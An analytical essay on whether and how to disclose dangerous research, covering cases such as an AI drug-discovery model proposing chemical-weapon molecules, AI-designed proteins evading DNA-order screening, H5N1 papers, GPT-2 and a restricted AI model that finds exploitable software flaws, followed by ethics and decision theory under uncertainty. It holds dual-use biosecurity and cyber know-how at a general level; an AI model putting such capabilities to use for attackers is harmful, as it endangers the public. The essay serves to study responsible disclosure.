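Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, used AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that specialises in protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about misuse at a conference. While preparing the talk, the team found that its software could propose toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, as readily as useful ones, though the team made none of the toxic ones.

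The researchers worked with a biosecurity scholar at King's College London and a scientist from the Swiss laboratory to decide what to do with the result. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the finding in March 2022 as a short journal comment, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They described the experiment in general terms and withheld the list of new molecules. They followed no formal decision procedure, and wrote that they had worked in the field for years without considering this kind of misuse.

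That admission is the best argument for publishing. If a team of specialists hadn't thought of the danger, other chemists who build such models probably hadn't either, and after a warning they could restrict access to their software. The comment recommended such restrictions, along with ethics training and a way to report concerns to the authorities.

The argument against publication is that the comment also showed potential attackers where to look, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Withholding the molecules didn't prevent that. Attackers would still need materials and laboratory skill to make a substance, so the comment may have helped few of them. For the same reason, the lack of known attacks since then is weak evidence that publication was wise.

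A checklist with a question about misuse, used when the company began its work, might have led the researchers to consider misuse years before the invitation prompted them to. By the time of the experiment, they knew the danger and needed advice on what to publish. The Quickscan, for example, would only have referred them to an adviser for that advice.

### DNA-order screening, 2023–2025

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They treated this as they would a serious software flaw, telling the people who could fix it before telling the public.

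Those people were easy to identify, because a small number of organisations write most of the screening software. The Microsoft team worked with several of these organisations, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists to test the tools and distribute improvements. *Science* published the result on 2 October 2025, about two years after the work began. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repaired tools caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work, so some could still get through.

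The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but leaves out data and code that would help someone exploit what the repair didn't fix. Researchers who want the withheld material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who they are and why they need it. Access is tiered, with stricter conditions for more sensitive files.

This arrangement is close to the one the US government sought in 2012 but could not find. The earlier problem was harder in one respect, because health officials in many countries would have needed the flu data quickly. In the recent case, the main repair to the screening tools was finished before anyone outside the project asked for the files. Even so, the new arrangement shows that a journal can publish a paper and let an independent body control part of its contents. Its effect now depends on how well that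 body judges applicants and how quickly it answers them, because a slow or overcautious body would keep the data from other people who could improve the defences.

The team followed a practice from computer security, which worked best for deciding whom to tell first because that field already had an answer. The procedure was weakest on what to remove from the paper. No written rule covered this, the reviewers in Diggans's account disagreed about it, and Wittmann's group had to settle it by negotiation.

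In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, almost every factor except completeness favoured disclosure to the repairers. A solution existed, a few organisations could install it, and they hadn't been aware of the full problem. The same factors are less useful for judging the public paper. Most of the measured benefit came before publication, so publication has to be justified by what it adds, such as alerting suppliers that hadn't updated their tools and letting other scientists check the work.

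### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them. The dangerous discovery was the model's general ability to find and exploit flaws, and each flaw it found was a smaller discovery that needed its own decision.

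Anthropic itself decided to restrict the model. Its written policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties safeguards to what its models can do, but according to the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, the policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the restriction, and nobody outside the company could have enforced it.

Anthropic first gave access to the model to companies that run or write much of the world's software, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important programs. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similarly capable tools.

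Anthropic used coordinated disclosure for individual flaws, withholding the details until a fix was available or a deadline had passed. A coordinator could assess each flaw with the SSVC decision tree. For some flaws, the company published hashes so that it could later prove what it had found, a method the Partnership on AI had suggested for delayed papers.

The computer-security analogy does fit this AI finding, because the weaknesses are in code and somebody can patch them. But there were too many to patch quickly, and Anthropic said at the announcement that more than 99% were still unrepaired. Volunteers maintain many widely used programs, and a volunteer who can handle two serious reports a week would need 50 weeks to get through 100. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also repair them faster, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

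Access restrictions also have to keep unauthorised people out. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group had used the model without permission through a contractor's systems. Even a short list of users can include someone with weak security, and each organisation added to the list brings in more defenders but also gives attackers another route to the model.

Caution and commercial interest are hard to separate here. The Partnership on AI warned that a company might call a release policy responsible when its real purpose was to protect intellectual property. A limited release also brings publicity and valuable customers. The motive matters less than whether the partners repaired flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, and an outsider would need the partners' repair records to find out.

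### What the procedures can take credit for

| Case | Who decided | Written rule | Time | Withheld | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Journals and US officials, on the advice of an expert board | Definition of concern and a list of points to consider | About 4½ and 6 months from the first recommendation | At first, both papers; in the end, little | Both papers appeared; new US policy |
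| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Its own release plan, without a stopping rule | 9 months | Larger versions, until their turn | OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| Drug-discovery model | The researchers | None | Months | New molecules | Publicity for the danger |
| DNA-order screening | Microsoft's team, its partners and a journal | None for this kind of finding; computer-security practice as a model | About 2 years | Sensitive data and code, now in tiers | Better screening, with some gaps |
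| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its policy did not require the restriction; coordinated disclosure for each flaw | Restricted from the announcement | The model, and details of unrepaired flaws | Partners could look for flaws early; reported unauthorised access |

The clearest success of coordinated disclosure is the improvement in DNA screening. Developers repaired the screening tools because researchers told them first, and the researchers tested the tools before and after the repair. This doesn't show that disclosure prevented an attack, because there might never have been one.

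The H5N1 procedure delayed publication and made the board examine both papers closely. It had little influence on the final decision, because new evidence and the lack of a secure channel were both reasons to publish in full. The members disagreed about how lethal the virus was, and a list of points to consider didn't settle that.

The staged release of GPT-2 produced nine months of research that OpenAI would otherwise have had less reason to organise. No misuse was visible, but that might also have been true if the company had released everything in February. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start, but how much that helped depends on how many flaws they repaired and how soon attackers had comparable tools. In the drug-discovery case, any credit belongs to the researchers' own judgement.

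None of the five cases can show that a procedure prevented a catastrophe. Even if publishing the H5N1 papers had raised the chance of a deliberate attack from zero to 1% a year, there would still have been an 87% chance of no attack in the 14 years since, so the absence of an attack over that period is nearly as likely after a bad decision as after a good one.

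## Can a moral choice be reduced to a procedure?

Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a dangerous finding and still disagree about publishing it, because they hold different views of what makes an act right. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, calls the dual-use dilemma inherently an ethical problem, but finds that scientists and security experts have made up most of the debate's participants.

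Philosophers disagree about whether a procedure could ever settle a moral question. Some think morality can be codified, meaning that someone could write rules that give the right answer to anyone who knows the facts. Others think following the rules will sometimes be wrong, however carefully they are written. If they are right, every checklist, decision tree and matrix will sometimes give bad advice, and no revision will fix this completely.

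### When does a scientist have a duty to prevent misuse?

One way to codify a duty is to state when it applies. In *Taking due care*, Kuhlau, Eriksson and colleagues (2008) set out criteria for preventable harm and use them to judge six obligations proposed for life scientists. They conclude that preventing and responding to bioterrorism are beyond a life scientist's responsibility. They consider it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider how their research could do harm, protect access to sensitive material, technology and knowledge, and report worrying activities. Even these duties have conditions, and they concern harm that is foreseeable and highly probable.

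This stops the public from expecting biologists to do police work. But "highly probable" is a demanding condition. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, yet on a strict reading scientists would have no duty to prevent it, while they would have a duty to prevent a near-certain harm to ten people. The hypothetical AI team with the cheaper training method would have to take the method's near-certain use for propaganda seriously but could disregard an unlikely catastrophe.

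Which risks are foreseeable also depends partly on the researchers themselves, as Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) notes. A researcher who never thinks about misuse will foresee none, so without the duty to consider possible harm, the other duties would be easy to escape.

Kuhlau later doubted that guidelines, codes and reviews were the best approach, according to the blog of Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics. In a thesis she defended in 2013, she used the same criteria but argued for an "ethic of deliberation". The university's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013) describes her proposal for structures in which the people concerned can talk, accept responsibility and share it. The criteria could still be useful in such discussions, because participants need some idea of what they are trying to establish.

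### Rules at the edges, judgement in the middle

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, propose firm rules only for the clearest cases. They hold that research is permissible unless there is a special reason against it, because knowledge and free inquiry are valuable in themselves, and that research meant to produce biological weapons for use or stockpiling is impermissible. The seven experiments of concern from the 2004 US report fall between these cases. Miller and Selgelid add four possible categories to the seven: sequencing the genes of pathogens, synthesising pathogens, any experiment with smallpox virus, and reviving pathogens from the past.

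One proposal for these cases uses expected harm as a crude measure of danger and divides the estimate among experts in different fields. Biologists estimate how likely the work is to produce a dangerous pathogen, security experts estimate how likely someone is to turn it into a weapon, and public-health experts estimate how much harm an attack would do. If their estimates were 10%, 1% and 100,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. The reviewers would then weigh this danger against the intended benefits.

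Miller and Selgelid warn against too much confidence in such estimates. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had added a single gene to mousepox virus to try to sterilise pest mice. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. Miller and Selgelid think arguably nobody could have realistically predicted this danger. They also acknowledge that adding up future benefits and harms may give too little weight to the rights of people alive now.

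Their most practical advice is to look for a third option before weighing the first two. For example, researchers torn between publishing and staying silent might publish in a form that only people with security clearance could replicate. The H5N1 board wanted something similar in 2012, but nobody had a workable way to provide it. The advice helps only when such an option exists, and the AI team has no useful way to redact its method.

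### McDowell's case against codification

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that no set of rules can capture what a good person knows. He rejects the view that people make moral decisions by starting from a general principle, seeing that the present case falls under it, and deducing what to do. A decision tree works roughly this way, with the designer supplying the principle and the user supplying the facts. McDowell thinks that anyone who tried to write down their whole moral outlook as rules would eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically seemed wrong, and not always because they had changed their mind.

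In his view, a good person instead has something like a trained eye for what matters in each situation. Kindness, for example, involves paying attention to people's feelings. But sometimes the important fact is that another person has a right, even though respecting it will upset someone. A kind person has to notice this, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. A checklist fits this view poorly because it covers considerations one at a time and may leave nobody responsible for seeing how they combine.

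McDowell rejects the objection that people who behave consistently must be following some rule, even if they can't state it. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes the correct numbers up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits both the usual continuation and this one. McDowell concludes that we shouldn't think of understanding a rule as a mechanism in the mind that automatically produces the right behaviour, so consistent moral judgement doesn't require a hidden formula either.

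This removes one reason to think a complete moral code must exist, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. "Add 2" is still a good rule. The case against a moral code depends more on the exceptions that keep turning up, and these may be rare in a narrow field. The SSVC tree covers one kind of decision about one kind of flaw, which is much easier than codifying a whole moral outlook.

The teaching handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) summarises another of McDowell's arguments, which appeals to hard cases. If moral decisions were deductions, a case would be hard only because nobody had been clever enough to apply the principles. If some cases are hard even for people who are clever enough, deduction may be the wrong model. A defender of rules can answer that many cases are hard because facts are missing. For instance, members of the H5N1 board disagreed partly about how lethal the virus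 was, and a complete set of moral rules wouldn't have settled that question.

### Between Ross and Dancy

The British philosopher W. D. Ross took a middle position in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Each one holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Having made a promise is always a reason to keep it, but saving a life may be a stronger reason to break it. Ross offered no formula for weighing the duties, so a person can know which ones apply and still have to judge what to do. The opening form in the RAND framework is similar, because everyone answers the same questions but the leadership has to weigh the answers.

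Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects even this much codification. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The same is true of reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red.

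*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) provides a useful test of Dancy's claim, although it doesn't discuss him. In its basic case, researchers who find a software flaw should tell the manufacturer before the public. In a variant, the manufacturer would use the courts to block publication and wouldn't repair the flaw. Telling the manufacturer first protects users in the basic case but leaves them exposed in the variant.

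A defender of rules could add an exception for manufacturers that sue. But Kohno and colleagues describe another variant, in which the company would sue the researchers and also start work on a repair at once, so the exception needs its own exception. Dancy would expect the exceptions to keep multiplying, and he may be right, but each version of the rule still handles more cases than the last. Someone dealing with next month's software flaws only needs a rule that is good enough for those flaws.

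McDowell also differs from Ross in thinking that a virtuous person sometimes doesn't weigh competing reasons at all. When courage requires someone to face a danger, the risk to their own life is no longer a reason to run away, because it has been "silenced," in McDowell's term. Similarly, a researcher who compares the citations a paper would earn with the deaths it might cause has already gone wrong, even if they conclude that the deaths matter more. The designer of a form can reproduce some of this by leaving citations out. Deciding what to leave out can therefore be as much a moral decision as deciding how to weigh what remains.

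### The moral theory inside a procedure

Any rule that turns facts into advice depends on a view of which facts matter and how they combine. Suppose, unrealistically, that the AI team knows how each of its options would affect people's well-being.

| Option | Effect on most people | Effect on people already persecuted by their government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | +100 | −30 | +70 |
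| Share with vetted university groups | +40 | −5 | +35 |
| Keep the method secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the team chooses the highest total, it will publish. If it has an absolute rule against knowingly giving oppressive governments a useful tool, it can't publish in full. If that rule allows some risk of a leak, the team may still share the method with vetted groups, and it will do so if it chooses the permitted option with the highest total. If it gives priority to the worst-off, and the persecuted people are the worst-off, it will keep the method secret.

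The team's moral theory also affects which facts the team needs. If a rival will publish the same method next week, the three totals will be almost equal, so a team that cares only about totals should find out whether the rumour is true. A team with an absolute prohibition on publishing has less reason to investigate, because the prohibition applies whatever the rival does. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ignore the rival and ask what the whole field should do is closer to rule utilitarianism, which recommends following the rules that would produce the best results overall.

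Researchers who accept the same moral theory can still disagree about whether to publish. Patients with a neglected disease might be even worse off than the persecuted people, and university research with cheaper models might help them. A team that gives priority to the worst-off would then have a reason to publish.

Existing procedures combine these ideas. The H5N1 board's list of points put a prohibition before weighing benefits against risks. Under Deception Research Levels, harm to vulnerable people can be enough to require strict safeguards. The RAND matrix resembles a calculation of totals but omits the benefits. A researcher who answers all its questions correctly may still disagree with the result on moral grounds.

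### One discovery under two theories

Kohno and colleagues wrote their dilemmas to make such disagreements visible. In one, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, and nobody can repair the device. Nobody would ever exploit the flaw, even if it became public, and specialists would learn nothing new from it. The researchers must either keep the flaw secret or disclose it to everyone, because anything they told doctors would leak.

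A utilitarian, who wants to produce the greatest net well-being, would stay silent. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, and some frightened patients would remove it or refuse to have it fitted. If 1,000 patients heard about the flaw and 2% reacted this way, those 20 would lose a total of 200 years of life. Others would keep the implant and live in fear of an attack that will never come. Kohno and colleagues reach the same answer whether they measure well-being by health, happiness or what patients would prefer, assuming that most would rather not know.

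A Kantian starts from the duties people owe each other, including the duty to treat everyone as an end and never merely as a means. Patients have a right to make an informed choice about what is in their bodies, so the researchers should tell them. This holds despite the 200 lost years and the assumption that most patients would prefer not to know.

The team's three main dilemmas all divide the two theories.

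| Question | Utilitarian answer | Kantian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should researchers reveal the flaw in the implant? | No | Yes |
| Should researchers study stolen job applications to expose bias in a hiring system, although many applicants want the data deleted? | Yes | No |
| Should a peer reviewer break confidentiality to warn their employer of a serious flaw in its product? | Yes | No |

Neither theory consistently favours openness. The utilitarian keeps the secret about the implant but reveals the one in the confidential paper, and the Kantian does the reverse.

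The SSVC tree would not settle the question about the implant. As with the cheaper training method, two of its answers would favour publication on the assumption that a notice lets users protect themselves, but here users have nothing to protect themselves from. The tree therefore gives the Kantian's answer some support, but for a reason that doesn't apply.

These dilemmas show that the theories can disagree, but not how often they do. Kohno and colleagues looked for cases that divide the theories and removed most of the uncertainty that real researchers face. They also sharpened the contrast by treating rights as absolute and leaving out the kind of duties Ross described. A follower of Ross would weigh the patients' right to know against the years they might lose, and could decide either way. In the basic case of a software flaw that the manufacturer can fix, both theories recommend telling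 the manufacturer first.

### What if the researcher doesn't know which theory is right?

One proposal is to treat moral theories somewhat like uncertain forecasts. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A theory's "choiceworthiness" score for an option is how strongly the theory supports choosing it. The researcher multiplies each score by the probability that the theory is correct, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest sum:

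Expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (probability of a theory × the option's choiceworthiness under it)

Suppose the AI team gives utilitarianism a 60% chance of being right and Kantian ethics 40%. Publishing scores +10 under utilitarianism and −20 under Kantian ethics, while withholding scores 0 under both. The expected choiceworthiness of publishing is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20), or −2, so the team should withhold the method. The team follows Kantian ethics here, even though it thinks that theory is less likely to be right, because the Kantian loss from publishing is twice the utilitarian gain.

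The main objection is that the theories may not share a common scale. If the Kantian score were −10 instead of −20, the result would be +2 and the team should publish. But the utilitarian score represents an amount of well-being, and nobody has shown how much well-being equals one violated right. An absolute prohibition is even harder to score. If the team gives it an infinitely negative score, a 1% chance that Kantian ethics is correct will outweigh any finite benefit.

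The team could rescale the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same under both theories. Publishing would then score +1 under one and −1 under the other, and its expected choiceworthiness would be 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. With only two options, this method always favours the one more likely to be right. It also ignores that the choice is more serious under one theory than the other, which was the reason for doing the calculation.

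The team could instead follow the most probable theory. This avoids comparing scores, but the result depends on how the team counts theories. Kohno and colleagues distinguish forms of utilitarianism based on happiness, preferences and objective measures such as health. If the team splits its 60% confidence in utilitarianism equally among these, each gets 20%. Kantian ethics, at 40%, then becomes the most probable theory, which changes the recommendation even though the team's beliefs are the same.

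Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by finding an option acceptable under every theory they take seriously, as Miller and Selgelid suggest. Kohno and colleagues note that real researchers with a flawed implant could take it to the US Food and Drug Administration. If the agency decided to publicise the flaw, it could work with healthcare providers to word the message to reduce alarm. Patients would learn about the flaw, and fewer would give up a device that keeps them alive.

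### Help for imperfect judges

A procedure can be useful without containing the whole of ethics, and McDowell's own account suggests why. Following Aristotle, he thinks people who fail to act well may partly see what the situation requires, but a desire to do something else clouds their view. The AI team has a finished result and a conference deadline in nine days, so its members want to publish. Rules they agreed on a year earlier, before they had a result to publish, could protect their judgment from that desire. McDowell doesn't draw this conclusion, but his argument that virtuous people don't work from a code is compatible with other people needing one.

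Moral theories give less protection against self-interest than a fixed procedure does, because someone can decide what they want and then look for a theory that supports it. Kohno and colleagues warn against this and encourage people to write down any interest they have in the outcome. They also suggest "ethics modelling", in which researchers list everyone the decision could affect and what each of them has at stake. For each possible decision, the researchers then record the benefits and harms and which rights it would respect or violate, both if an adversary appears and if none does.

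This method doesn't produce a verdict, but it makes some things harder to forget, such as the kind of misuse that the drug-discovery researchers had overlooked for years. It can't make people answer honestly, and the experiment on the ACM code of ethics found no significant effect from reading good principles.

Motives matter less in a procedure for handling dangerous discoveries than they do in Kant's ethics. Kohno and colleagues point out that, for a Kantian, completing an ethics review only because the university requires it is not a moral act. But the review protects people just as well whatever the researcher's reason for completing it.

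The objections of McDowell and Dancy apply most directly to a form whose instructions nobody may question. A designer can let researchers depart from the recommendation if they name the feature of the case that the form missed, which also shows the designer what to add. But a team that badly wants to publish will easily find unusual features, so the designer could require an outsider's agreement for any departure that would release more information. That makes sense for a pathogen or a training method, which nobody can recall after publication. If criminals are already exploiting a software flaw, the team should instead need the outsider's agreement to stay silent.

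## What if nobody can put a probability on the harm?

A team can agree on which outcomes matter and how much, yet have no idea how likely those outcomes are. Calculating expected value requires a probability for every outcome, and so does weighing moral theories by how likely each is to be right. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who can't supply those probabilities.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

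In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people often confuse. People facing a risk know the odds, either because the possibilities are symmetrical, as with a fair die, or because they have long records, as with house fires. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for anyone to measure the odds.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND use the term "deep uncertainty" for decisions in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. They may also not know all the possible outcomes. The researchers who altered mousepox virus, for example, could hardly have assigned a probability to a result they hadn't thought of.

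Some decision theorists reply that anyone can put a probability on the harm, since a person's willingness to bet reveals one. But this probability describes that person's confidence and doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it. If one reviewer sincerely estimates 1% and another 20%, and neither has evidence that would change the other's mind, they can't calculate an expected value that both accept.

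### Two estimates of the same danger

Two detailed estimates of the same risk can be far apart, as a dispute about influenza research shows. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), where they multiplied a chain of factors to estimate how many people an accident with such a flu virus might kill. Fouchier, whose H5N1 work had started the controversy, also multiplied a chain of factors in his reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), but said that Lipsitch and Inglesby had ignored the precautions in his laboratory.

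| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year | None of those 4 was viral, so less than 1 in 70,000 per person per year |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | Multiply by 0.35 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | Multiply by 0.2 |
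| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60%, divided by 100 because treated workers shed less virus, by 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus is adapted to ferrets |
| Result | 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years, for a facility with 10 workers |

Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated the deaths. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion, as past flu pandemics had, and that 1% to 60% of those infected would die. They first put the total at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, then corrected it to between 20 million and 1.6 billion in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015). Multiplying the corrected range by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work. Fouchier called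 death tolls of this size unrealistic but offered no total of his own.

At the upper end of both ranges, Lipsitch and Inglesby's probability is more than 30 million times Fouchier's. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, compared the two estimates and noted that Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe.

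Three of Fouchier's factors, the 10 and the two 100s, account for a 100,000-fold difference. He wrote that he assumed the 10 because nobody had measured the effect of those precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby called that factor arbitrary in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). They argued that vaccination and drugs would probably make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure in time, and in some earlier accidents nobody did.

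Even if Fouchier accepted 5 for the treatment factor and dropped the other two, his estimate would be one escape in about 1.7 million years. Much of the remaining gap comes from the starting rate. Fouchier's rate counted everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, including people who seldom went in. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred records from one US institute, which showed 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1% per full-time year, some 700 times Fouchier's rate. They also pointed out that finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15% (3 divided by 2,044), slightly below the 0.2% they had used.

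The two sides also imagined different accidents. Fouchier's precautions protect people in his own building. But in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent out dangerous material because they believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. Vaccinating workers in the laboratory that sends the material doesn't protect workers in the laboratory that receives it.

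A reason to doubt an experiment's danger can also be a reason to doubt its benefit. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the experiments were supposed to show which wild viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of the ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would be focusing on the wrong strain at least three times out of four.

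For the official assessment, the US government hired Gryphon Scientific to measure the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that missing data forced the company to report relative risks instead, meaning how much riskier one experiment is than another. Human error was the largest part of the risk, but they found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, so they had to take most of their rates from the aerospace and nuclear industries.

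Gryphon did include a rough calculation of absolute risk. *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argues that Gryphon "basically guesses" the most important number, the yearly chance of an escape. The final risk is that number multiplied by the other factors, so a guess ten times too high makes the risk ten times too high. According to Undark, a science magazine, some experts think nobody can produce reliable figures from the existing data.

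All these estimates concern accidents, which at least leave records. The chance of deliberate misuse depends on what unknown people will decide to do. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis written for NIH, Selgelid (2016) considers it unrealistic to calculate expected value for such experiments, because nobody can list all the outcomes or estimate how likely and how bad each one is.

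### Three options and an unknown probability

Suppose the hypothetical AI team with the cheaper training method can publish it, share it only with people who could build defences, or withhold it. The method will either prove harmless or lead to a catastrophe. The team can put rough values on the results, in arbitrary units, but can't justify a probability for either outcome.

| Option | Method proves harmless | Catastrophe follows |
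|---|---|---|
| Publish | +200 | −1,000 |
| Share with defenders | +150 | −400 |
| Withhold | 0 | −300 |

Withholding still scores −300 in the bad case, because somebody else may find the method when nobody is prepared. For simplicity, the team's choice affects only how bad the bad case is, not how likely it is.

If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, the expected values are:

- Publish: 200 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 200 − 1,200*p*
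- Share: 150 × (1 − *p*) − 400 × *p* = 150 − 550*p*
- Withhold: −300*p*

Publishing and sharing are equally good when 50 = 650*p*, so *p* is 1/13, or about 7.7%. Sharing and withholding are equally good when 150 = 250*p*, so *p* is 60%. The team should therefore publish if *p* is below 7.7%, share if it is between 7.7% and 60%, and withhold if it is above 60%.

A team can use this calculation without a precise probability. If everyone agrees that the chance is between 10% and 50%, they can share the method without settling on an exact number. If some members say 2% and others say 20%, they know that this disagreement affects the decision.

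An expected-value calculation sometimes depends on a difference in probability that nobody could reliably estimate. In a hypothetical example from Selgelid, refraining from a flu experiment leads to 10 million expected deaths and doing it leads to 9.66 million, so expected value favours the experiment. The experiment's figure includes a 0.06% chance of an accident that kills 2.5 billion people. If that chance were 0.08%, the experiment's expected toll would rise to 10.16 million, and expected value would favour refraining.

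### The best worst case and the smallest regret

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The team finds the worst result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Here the worst result of withholding is −300, compared with −1,000 and −400 for the other options, so the team withholds.

Maximin suits people who can't afford to lose. Selgelid describes a bet on a die that costs $100,000 if a six comes up and pays $20,001 otherwise. The bet's expected value is about 83 cents, but most people would be foolish to stake their house on it, and under maximin they would refuse.

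The rule takes no account of how much the team gives up by withholding. If the worst result of sharing were −301 instead of −400, the team would still have to withhold, giving up 150 in the good case to avoid losing one extra unit in the bad one. This holds even if the team considers the catastrophe almost impossible. An optimist could equally well use maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible result, and share because of the +200.

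Minimax regret uses both columns. Regret is the difference between what the team gets and the most it could have got had it known the truth. A team that withholds the method has a regret of 200 if the method proves harmless, because publishing would have been best. A team that publishes has a regret of 700 if a catastrophe follows, because withholding would have been best.

| Option | Regret if harmless | Regret if catastrophe | Largest regret |
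|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Share with defenders | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The team chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is sharing. Many people would find this more sensible than maximin's answer, because sharing is close to the best choice in either case.

But the team's choice can depend on an option it rejects. Suppose somebody suggests spending heavily on defences before telling anyone, which would score −250 if the method is harmless and −100 if a catastrophe follows. The best score if a catastrophe follows is now −100, so the largest regrets become 900 for publishing, 300 for sharing, 200 for withholding and 450 for the new option. The team should now withhold, although it has learned nothing about sharing or withholding. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted by adding the right option to the list.

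A team using maximin only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, but minimax regret also requires it to know how much worse one outcome is than another. If the team can't agree whether a catastrophe after publication would be twice or ten times as bad as one after withholding, its regret table is as doubtful as a probability estimate would have been.

### When precaution is justified

Many policymakers handle uncertainty with a precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment, contains a mild version. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By the same principle, the AI team can't ignore the catastrophe just because nobody has proved it possible, but the principle doesn't tell the team which option to choose.

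A stronger version prohibits any action that might cause serious harm. Selgelid reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that this can rule out every option. Growing genetically modified crops might do serious damage, but so might refusing to grow them, if they could have prevented a famine. The AI team has the same problem, because all three of its options lead to a large loss in the bad case. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they notice some dangers more than others. A team that pictures criminals using its paper may forget the harm from leaving defenders unprepared.

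Sunstein proposes a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophes that are more than a remote possibility. This avoids the contradiction, but somebody has to decide how likely a catastrophe must be for the principle to apply. A reviewer who used Fouchier's estimate would probably not apply it, but one who used Lipsitch and Inglesby's might.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner takes a different approach in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He treats precaution as a form of maximin and, building on conditions set out by John Rawls, says when it is reasonable to use it:

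1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities, or good reason to discount what they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee.
3. The alternatives have outcomes they couldn't accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Without the fourth condition, a far-fetched disaster story could be used to stop any project. Applying the condition requires some judgement of likelihood, but a much rougher one than calculating expected value does.

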